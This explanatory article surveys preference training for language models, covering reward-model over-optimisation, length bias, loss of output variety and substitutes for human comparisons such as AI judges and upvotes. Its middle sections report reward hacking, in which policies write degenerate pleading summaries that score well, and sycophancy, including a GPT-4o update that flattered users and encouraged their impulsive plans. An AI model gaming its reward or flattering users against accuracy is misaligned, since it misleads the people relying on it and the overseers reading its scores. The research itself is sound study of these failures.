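|---|---|---|
| Experts, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Experts clearly preferred human writing to that of prompted models, but they preferred the AI writing after the models were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning also removed traits that made the models' writing easy to recognise. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts had tended to dislike the passages that the program flagged most strongly, partly because of their clichés.

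This fine-tuning used no preferences, however. GPT-4o learned to turn a summary of a passage into the author's original. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) also reports gains from learning from novels. Five readers preferred the trained system's scripts to an untrained version's in 49 of 75 comparisons, though two of the readers had co-written the paper.

The passages were also short, and the summaries supplied the events, so the test measured prose more than storytelling. A model that writes a convincing page in Moshfegh's style may still be unable to plan a novel. The models tested date from 2024, however, and newer ones may need less help to write well.

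### Whether readers agree enough

Some people doubt that a single score can represent literary taste, because readers want different things. Others think skilled readers agree closely enough for a model to learn from them. The blind test supports the second view for experts but not for general readers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among experts about writing quality was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers.

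A reward model could therefore learn a good deal from one expert's choice but very little from one general reader's. Averaging many readers' choices, as with the New Yorker captions, would show the tastes those readers share but hide most of their differences.

The experts' agreement may partly reflect their shared training. All but one of the 28 had studied for the same kind of degree, and all lived in the United States. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons that the experts and 131 general readers gave for their choices. Experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. General readers mostly mentioned clarity, flow and emotional effect, and often preferred a passage because it was easier to follow. The two groups seem to judge by different standards, so general readers' choices are not just a less reliable version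 of the experts'.

As with jokes, a reward model trained on one group's standards may predict another group's choices poorly. The model trained on professional edits did no better than guessing at predicting which chatbot answers the public preferred. It also scored 24% on Xia's sets of four stories, about the same as guessing, though it was trained on single paragraphs, which may have made it less accurate on whole stories.

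*StoryLens* (2026) describes a system that rewrites stories to suit a particular reader instead of applying a single standard. Its rewrites scored higher on an automatic measure of fit to the target readers' preferences than those of strong models that had only been prompted. The system needs information about each reader, which a general-purpose model may not have.

For a model with one reward score, the evidence favours training on the judgments of one chosen group of readers. In the blind test, experts chose prompted AI writing 27% of the time and general readers 57%. Weighting the two groups equally would give 42%, which would suggest a mild preference for human writing that neither group had.

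## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard on learned preferences?

A model trained hard on learned preferences can write text that scores well but that people dislike. It can also exaggerate its raters' biases, such as a taste for long or flattering answers, and its writing often becomes less varied. These faults can start in the raters' choices, in the reward model fitted to those choices, or in the training that follows, so a fix for one fault may not help with another.

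### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation begins when the policy writes text unlike the text in the reward model's training comparisons, because the reward model's scores are unreliable there. Stiennon and colleagues measured this in 2020 by training several policies against the same early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written.

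Light training improved the summaries. Under heavier training, the reward model's predicted approval kept rising while raters' actual approval fell. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so summaries with higher predicted scores tended to be worse. According to OpenAI, the best summaries scored about as high as the top 1% of the users' own summaries. The reward model's training data probably contained few summaries that deserved a higher score, which may be why its scores were of little use beyond that point.

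The garbled gymnastics summary, with its "negatively effecting long term fitness progress", came from a policy 250 nats from its starting model, while the best 2020 policy was 14 nats away. Over a 48-token summary, 250 nats makes each token about 180 times as probable as it was under the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from the heavily trained policy, and they reuse the same phrases whatever the post is about. In one about a broken fridge, the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair. The summaries still convey roughly what happened, but the policy had learned wording that earned a high score on almost any post.

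All eight summaries contain the word "pls", and most end by begging for help. A separate test may explain this. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger model. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people do ask for advice, so a request for help usually belonged in the summary. The heavily trained policy learned from an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which may well have made the same mistake.

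Over-optimisation also happens with ROUGE. In the 2020 best-of-N test, the quality of summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and lower than that of summaries chosen by a reward model, and fell much faster as the number of candidates rose towards 2,048.

### A formula for the peak

Measuring this curve with people is expensive, because each point on it takes many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

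$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The constant α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it.

For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. With these numbers, nobody would lose the whole gain through best-of-N, but reinforcement learning can easily reach 16 nats.

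Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Larger reward models reached higher peaks, as did those trained on more comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount.

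The KL penalty did not change the gold score that policies reached at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

They also considered why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise that varies just as much. Choosing summaries with high scores then partly selects for noise, and if both are normally distributed, on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. The cause must be something else, such as errors that get larger as the text gets stranger, which would fit the begging summaries.

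### Later work on over-optimisation

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished outputs.

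Developers who watch only the training score can miss that the model is getting worse. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes runs that look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while results on other tests peak and then decline. The simplest remedy is to test the model regularly with something other than the reward and keep the version from before the decline, as the MusicRL team did.

Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest outputs, as OpenAI did in batches in 2020. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this method with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, and training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest. But the gains diminished after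 three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setup they tried. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a larger set of comparisons can help. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the average gain in true quality, Δ, can't exceed

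$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread in quality among possible outputs, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement, and with a strict limit on KL divergence, more comparisons don't help.

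The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, for the same reason that the best of many random draws does. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only about 3.9. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The best gain at each amount of data closely followed the square root of the logarithm, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow roughly as log M. For the 64,832 comparisons of 2020, that gives about 11 nats, not far from the best policy's 14. The match may be partly luck, since the rule leaves out constants and PPO reaches the same improvement at a higher KL divergence than best-of-N.

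### A taste for longer text

The 2020 reward model favoured longer summaries more than its raters did. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with summaries that people had edited to improve them. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When an edit made the summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time.

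People also chose improvements that lengthened the text more often than ones that shortened it. That may be reasonable, since adding a missing fact can help more than cutting an unnecessary one. But the reward model's gap between the two kinds of edit was about twice as large as the raters'. It had learned a real tendency in their choices but exaggerated it, and the policies trained on its scores wrote almost up to the token limit.

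The cause may be which texts the raters happened to compare. If the better of two answers is usually the longer one, a reward model can predict most choices from length alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases to the training data of widely used reward models. The researchers added pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was marked as the loser, then retrained the reward models. This cut the average mismatch with people's preferences by 6.9%, so most of it remained. The LitBench team had gone further by removing pairs until longer stories won only half the time. That method works only for a bias that someone has thought to measure.

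### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model praised users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

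A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment of the probable cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers. It thought the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not say how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

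Before release, the update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It has since said that it would add such a test, let problems with a model's personality block a release, and invite some users to try new models early.

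Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user wrongly believes that nobody over 25 can learn gymnastics, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers. If agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher than corrections and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5, the ideal policy agrees 54% of the time. With β at 0.25, it agrees 76% of the time. The same training reduces agreement if corrections score higher, and it can't introduce agreement if the starting model never agrees with the false belief.

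Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement as N grew, and on the rest it produced less. So preference training encourages flattery on a large minority of questions.

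Raters may reward agreement with a mistaken belief because it seems kind, or because they hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem of shared beliefs is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. They did not test this, but users who click a thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own messages. If Shapira and colleagues are right, independent raters would be safer judges of whether an answer is true.

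They proposed subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, with the penalty just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. They proved that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but didn't train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, because a policy trained hard against an unreliable detector could learn to flatter people in ways the detector misses.

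### Why the outputs become alike

Models trained on preferences also tend to keep giving similar answers, and in fiction they even reuse characters' names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions "Elara" as typical of Google's Gemma models and "Elias" as typical of some others.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with versions given further training, including RLHF. The base models did better at picking random numbers, at games such as rock-paper-scissors, and at original creative writing. The further-trained models picked 7 too often, became almost completely predictable at some points in the games, and favoured pleasant writing over originality. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

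That comparison covers all the training after pretraining, so it can't show which stage caused the harm. The paper on characters' names cites work by Liu (not the Liu of the summarisation study) that separates the stages and finds that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After training, all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. This figure may overstate the problem for stories and jokes, because agreement isn't a fault when a question has one right answer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports a slightly different pattern. When researchers asked models for random draws, the answers became more concentrated at every stage after pretraining, although the same models could correctly describe the distribution they were meant to draw from.

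One explanation is that raters prefer familiar text. A different Zhang and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and called it typicality bias, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two jokes about coffee are equally funny, but the starting model produces the more familiar one four times as often as the other. If raters' preference for familiar text adds 0.14 points to that joke's score and β is 0.05, as it was in 2020, the ideal policy produces it about 66 times as often as the other.

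Typicality bias is probably not the only cause of reduced variety. Training on the score can reduce variety even if raters don't prefer familiar text, because it shifts probability towards whatever scores highest, and a joke that is only slightly less funny can almost disappear. *Sample What You Say* also lists sharpening, in which training concentrates a model on the outputs it already favours.

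Zhang's team proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee rather than one, with a probability for each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The method relies on the model having retained the less typical jokes. The finding that models can describe a distribution they can't sample from suggests that they often retain such jokes.

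Ling and colleagues instead tested whether a model would become more creative if it flattered people less. They told each model to be sycophantic, collected 400 of its answers, and trained it to make such answers less probable when it wasn't told to flatter. They gave little weight to the first 15 tokens of each answer, because otherwise training would mostly remove openings like "You are absolutely right!" and leave the flattery that followed.

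On opinion questions about language technology, the rate at which a Llama model sided with the user fell from 99% to 50%, about the level of guessing. On a test of how unrelated a list of nouns is, its score rose only from 81.6 to 82.5, and a Qwen model's rose from 71.3 to 73.2. No people judged these results or the stories from the same experiment, so the link between flattery and dull writing is plausible but weakly supported.

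In the New Yorker caption study, tuning made the captions more varied, the opposite of the usual pattern. The study's model, Mistral 7B, had already been trained to follow instructions, so its output may have lost much of its variety before the study began. Fine-tuning on human captions could then have restored some of it. Best-of-N sampling, which skipped that fine-tuning, produced captions that were more alike.

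### Raters, reward model or training

Flattery comes from the raters. If people choose answers because they agree with them, a reward model that predicts those choices perfectly will reward agreement, and more comparisons of the same kind will make it do so more precisely. The begging summaries were the reward model's error, since raters rejected them on sight. The preference for length came from both the raters and the reward model, as did the copying in 2019 if raters used copying as a shortcut when judging. Loss of variety can start with raters preferring the familiar, but training would cause some of it even if the raters and the reward model were perfect.

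Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but can't create one. This is consistent with what happens with flattery and length, where heavier training exaggerates a preference already present in the scores. It explains the loss of variety less well, because even when the scores correctly rate one kind of output as slightly better, training can make the model produce it almost every time. Lighter training reduces all of these problems, but also some of the intended improvement.

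Fresh comparisons mainly correct the reward model's errors. The simulations by Gao, Wolf and Aouad can't show whether fresh comparisons would also reduce flattery, because each simulation uses a large reward model as the ground truth. If that model favoured flattery, a flattering policy would count as a success. OpenAI had a similar problem with its April 2025 update, which it tested partly by whether users liked it, and they did.

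## Can good examples, upvotes or AI judges replace human comparisons?

For short summaries, an AI judge can make most of the comparisons at less than a tenth of the cost of human ones. A small set of excellent examples can also replace many human comparisons, if somebody can write or find them. Upvotes are free but need careful filtering, and quality labels on training text have worked best for faults that a program can detect. With every substitute, people still choose the examples, set the criteria or check the results.

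### A test that nobody ran in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 experiment did not show whether training on preferences beats training on demonstrations that cost the same to collect. Their supervised models imitated the TL;DRs Reddit users wrote for their own posts, so the preference-trained models may have done better partly because they learned from better data.

It is hard to guess whether carefully written summaries would have worked better than comparisons that took the same amount of time. If writing a careful summary takes five times as long as choosing between two, people could have written about 13,000 summaries in the time spent on the 64,832 comparisons. The supervised models learned from about nine times as many Reddit summaries, but most of those were ordinary. Later experiments suggest that a few thousand good examples can improve a model more than a much larger number of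 ordinary ones, but they don't settle whether good examples would also have beaten the comparisons.

### What rankings added to demonstrations

OpenAI later compared both kinds of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave the reward model between 6 comparisons (for four answers) and 36 (for nine).

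Contractors preferred the preference-trained model 73% of the time over an equally large one that had only imitated demonstrations. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The 2020 summarisation project did not check its results with a separate group like this.

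So comparisons can add a lot to demonstrations. But the winning model had learned from both, which took contractors more work, and nobody knows how well the other model would have done if they had spent those extra hours writing more demonstrations. Only about 4% of users' prompts asked for summaries, though almost half asked the model to generate text of some kind.

The choice of demonstrations also mattered in this project. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. These versions beat the model that had imitated the contractors only 27% and 30% of the time. The public collections were weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

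Comparisons had also helped the researchers pick the supervised model. After one pass through the demonstrations, it got worse at predicting examples it had not seen, but with further passes its answers earned higher scores from the reward model and higher ratings from the contractors. The researchers therefore trained it for 16 passes and chose the final version by its reward model scores rather than by how well it predicted demonstrations.

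### One thousand good examples

LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, is the best-known attempt to do without preference training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts with answers. They then gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and other models, and asked online workers to compare LIMA's answers with the others.

Workers judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. In their judgment, LIMA matched or beat Google's Bard in 58% of cases and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained to imitate 52,000 examples.

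Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use when talking to users. Their results support this for ordinary requests, but comparing their model, LIMA, with DaVinci003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models had different pretraining. They also did not test whether training on human comparisons would have improved LIMA.

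LIMA still used human preferences, but to choose training examples. The researchers took popular questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and paired each with its top-voted answer, provided that answer had a score of at least 10. They selected 150 stories and poems by hand from the most upvoted posts on WritingPrompts, and wrote 200 answers themselves. They also chose the final version of the model by hand, because how well it predicted text did not reliably indicate how good its answers were.

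In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested the effect of this selection by training one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's answers half a point higher on a six-point scale. This is consistent with the New Yorker experiment, where imitating mostly mediocre captions made a model less funny. Imitation can work well for a kind of writing if someone can find enough excellent examples of it.

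### When demonstrations are enough

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training models, says that imitation "cannot reach anything you can only judge." LIMA could reach a high standard through imitation because its examples were the best of many people's answers. *What Broke & Why* also recommends starting with imitation, because a model must produce recognisable attempts at a task before anyone can usefully grade them.

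When people can demonstrate the right answer, training by trial and error may add little. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on a task that a program can check. Training on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised a model's score on the harder problems from 0.31 to 0.79. Further trial-and-error training with GRPO improved results by only 0.22 points out of 100 on familiar kinds of problem, which could be due to chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar kinds.

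After training on the demonstrations, the model made mostly the same mistakes in every answer to a prompt, so GRPO had little to compare. These results may not apply to writing, because there is no single correct joke or story to demonstrate, and a model's attempts at one usually vary in quality.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model on people's comparisons and then using reinforcement learning often works better than training the policy on the comparisons directly. This is puzzling because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from their comparisons, so it can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. Direct training should therefore work at least as well.

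The explanation they find best supported is that judging is simpler to learn than writing. The comparisons may teach a reward model a fairly simple rule for what people like. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, instead of all ways of writing. This advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and a two-line summary may be closer to that case than a short story is.

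### Learning from two weak answers

Comparisons can also teach a model something when both answers are worse than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from models weaker than the ones they wanted to improve. They either fine-tuned a model on the better answer in each pair or used DPO to make it prefer that answer to the worse one. The table shows average scores on eight tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

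| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the better answer | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Preferring the better answer to the worse | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating the answers made both models worse, closer to the level of the weaker writers, while preference training on the same answers improved the models slightly. The models learned which way to change from the difference between the answers, which Geng and colleagues call the delta.

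The gymnastics summaries from the first section show how this can happen. Neither the San Jose summary nor the garbled one mentions that the man is already athletic. A model trained to imitate the San Jose summary learns to leave this out. Training a model to prefer that summary to the garbled one doesn't particularly encourage the omission, because both summaries leave it out. The model mostly learns to avoid garbled accusations and swearing.

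A simpler experiment shows that preference training can push a model far beyond its examples. Before training, a Llama model put an average of 5.9 bold headings in each answer. Imitating answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when the researchers trained the model to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it produced 81, making nearly every word a heading. With the preference reversed, it produced 1.1. The result of 81 is also a clear case of over-optimisation, because the pairs favoured more headings without setting an upper limit.

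Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used GPT-4o to pick the best answers from several strong models. Geng's team replaced those answers with ones from a 3-billion-parameter model and paired them with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. They always treated the larger model's answer as better, without judging individual pairs. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 standard tests.

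Model size is a reasonable guide to quality in mathematics or general knowledge, but perhaps a poor one for wit. For writing, Geng and colleagues' suggestion of pairing weak outputs with people's light edits of them seems more promising. The reward model trained on professional writers' edits of AI paragraphs already used such pairs, with some success. However, Geng and colleagues found that the better text in each pair should not be much worse than what the model already writes.

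### Quality labels in the training text

A model can also be trained on text labelled by quality, then prompted with the best label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces this approach to CTRL, a 2019 model trained on documents that each began with a code for their source. A user could then type a code to get text in that source's style.

Gwern had controlled the style of his generated poems in the same way, by putting the poet's name before each poem in the training data. But in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he doubts that a "5 stars:" prefix would work.

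His doubt concerned whether a model could learn what the label means. Even if it learns this perfectly, the label has a limited effect. The probability of a text x, given the label "good", is

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = p(x)\,\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

Asking a model for text with a quality label gives a formula like the one for RLHF's ideal policy, with the chance that a text gets the label in place of the exponential of its reward. Because that chance can't be more than 1, a label that 10% of texts have can make any one text at most ten times as probable, which keeps the model's KL divergence from its usual behaviour within 2.3 nats. The best 2020 summarisation policy moved 14 nats. To allow that much movement, the label would have to be reserved for about one text in 1.2 million, and the model would see very few examples of it. The real gap is smaller, because PPO uses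 more KL divergence than necessary, but a quality label is still a milder form of optimisation that can't improve the text as much as RLHF might and is less likely to ruin it.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labels from the start of pretraining. A program scored each sentence for offensive language, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then asked it for the good kind. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. Deleting the bad text also worked well, but in two of the three tasks, it made the model noticeably less capable.

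Adding the markers early worked better than adding them late. In a test on leaks of personal information, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

These experiments used models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Despite the paper's title, programs produced the scores, and the same programs judged the results. An insult is also much easier to spot in a single sentence than a weak plot, so the results don't disprove Gwern's prediction about poems.

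Other work gives mixed evidence on quality labels. *Metadata Conditioning* mentions research from 2024 in which asking for a high score led to text that people preferred. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that putting web addresses before documents sped up pretraining, but putting quality scores there did not. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), quality scores can help if they are detailed enough, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. The last two papers measured how quickly a model learns, not whether it can write well on request.

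*Introspective X Training* (2026) comes closest to answering Gwern's objection. It puts either one of five labels, from low to high, or a written critique before each training text. A critique can describe a story's lively dialogue and abrupt ending, which a star rating can't.

### Upvotes as free comparisons

Websites hold billions of votes on jokes, stories and answers, and any two posts with different scores can form a comparison. But a post's score depends on how many people saw it as well as how much they liked it. Suppose 10,000 people see one joke and 2% vote for it, while 1,000 people see another and 10% vote for it. The first gets 200 votes and the second gets 100, so a model trained on this comparison would learn to score the first joke higher, even though readers liked it less.

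LitBench corrected for the age of posts by using only pairs in which the newer story had more votes. This doesn't fully correct for visibility, because a site may show a story to more people after a few early votes, whatever its quality.

People also upvote answers for reasons other than helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues let a program select answers from Stack Exchange but not from Reddit, where witty or sarcastic comments often get more votes than helpful ones. Those votes might help someone training a model to tell jokes, but they are a problem for anyone who wants useful advice or summaries of posts like the one about gymnastics.

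In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from votes on Reddit comments. After they corrected for length, these models were not meaningfully better than the supervised model. The votes may not be the only cause, because the result was the same when an AI judge chose between the comments instead.

### AI judges on the same Reddit summaries

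Lee and colleagues at Google also ran the most direct test of whether AI can replace human raters. They took the pairs of summaries that OpenAI's raters had compared in 2020 and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, choose the better summary in each pair. They then trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI's. They used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 that had already learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries.

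The AI judge read the post and both summaries, wrote down its reasoning, and gave a probability that each summary was better. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so the judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

People then compared the trained models' summaries with those of the supervised model.

| Source of the reward | Preferred to the supervised model |
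|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 73% |
| Comparisons by a large AI judge | 71% |
| Comparisons by an AI judge the size of the policy | 68% |
| Scores given directly by that small AI judge | 74% |

When people directly compared summaries from the models in the first two rows, they preferred each model's summaries 50% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI's comparisons cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining human and AI comparisons was no better than using the human ones alone.

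In the last row, the judge scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. This avoids one cause of over-optimisation, which is that a reward model fitted to old summaries may not work on new ones. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from training on the small judge's comparisons 60% of the time. The policy can still exploit the judge's biases.

Lee and colleagues tested the large judge only on pairs where the original rater was very confident, and it agreed with the human choices 78% of the time. That is slightly higher than the 73% to 77% agreement between people that they note OpenAI had estimated, but the confident pairs are easier to judge. The smallest judge agreed with people 63% of the time, but its comparisons still improved the summaries.

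The two main models also made slightly different mistakes. The one trained on human comparisons sometimes made up plausible details, such as the writer's age. The one trained on AI comparisons sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer hadn't asked that. This resembles the pleas for help in OpenAI's over-optimised summaries. In a blind check of 70 examples, people found no significant difference between the two models in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

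### Where AI judges get their standards

The result for summaries doesn't hold for jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov asked a language model which of two jokes was better, with no further guidance. It agreed with Reddit voters 41% of the time, with paid raters 32% of the time and with visitors to their own joke website 37% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. For agreement with the paid raters to be as low as 32%, either the model tended to pick the joke they liked less or some of its answers did not count as valid choices.

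Their competition system matched people's choices much more often. It used a kind of rubric, or list of written criteria, with weights fitted to human comparisons. The system matched people only 45% to 63% of the time when a language model rated each joke separately on the same criteria instead of comparing two jokes.

Someone can write a rubric without collecting comparisons, but they have to know what readers value. OpenAI had already worked out the criteria for summaries, and detailed instructions still raised the rate at which Lee's judge agreed with people only from 76.1% to 77.4%. Asking the judge to reason first brought this to 78.0%. On creative writing, a list of criteria also helped GPT-5.2 only slightly.

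Generative judges have had mixed results on stories, and they can also depend on human choices. In the screenwriting project, the judge learned its reasons from Gemini but its standard from the screenwriters.

Lee's judge, PaLM 2, had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, so RLHF had not shaped its choices. Even so, the researchers tested different instructions and kept those that made its choices best match several thousand human comparisons, and people judged the final summaries. Most chatbots now used as judges, by contrast, have had preference training, so their choices partly reflect the preferences of earlier raters.

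An AI judge is good for cheaply and repeatedly applying a standard that people have already agreed on, but less useful for finding out what a new audience likes. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify the judge's biases, and say that human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

### What laboratories still pay people for

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert writes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

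Cost helps explain why many new projects use only AI feedback. A fairly small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000 and delivers new data every week for six weeks. Much of the data may be unusable until the laboratory and the supplier agree on what they want. By comparison, GPT-4o's judgments of answers to 271,000 prompts for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000.

Comparisons also go out of date as the model changes, so a laboratory can't buy one large collection and use it for years. Demonstrations last longer, because any model can imitate a good answer regardless of who wrote it. An AI judge can compare a new model's answers as soon as the model writes them.

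Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models. Besides comparing answers, people write the prompts that determine which subjects a model is trained on and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Lambert expects AI to take over more of the comparing.
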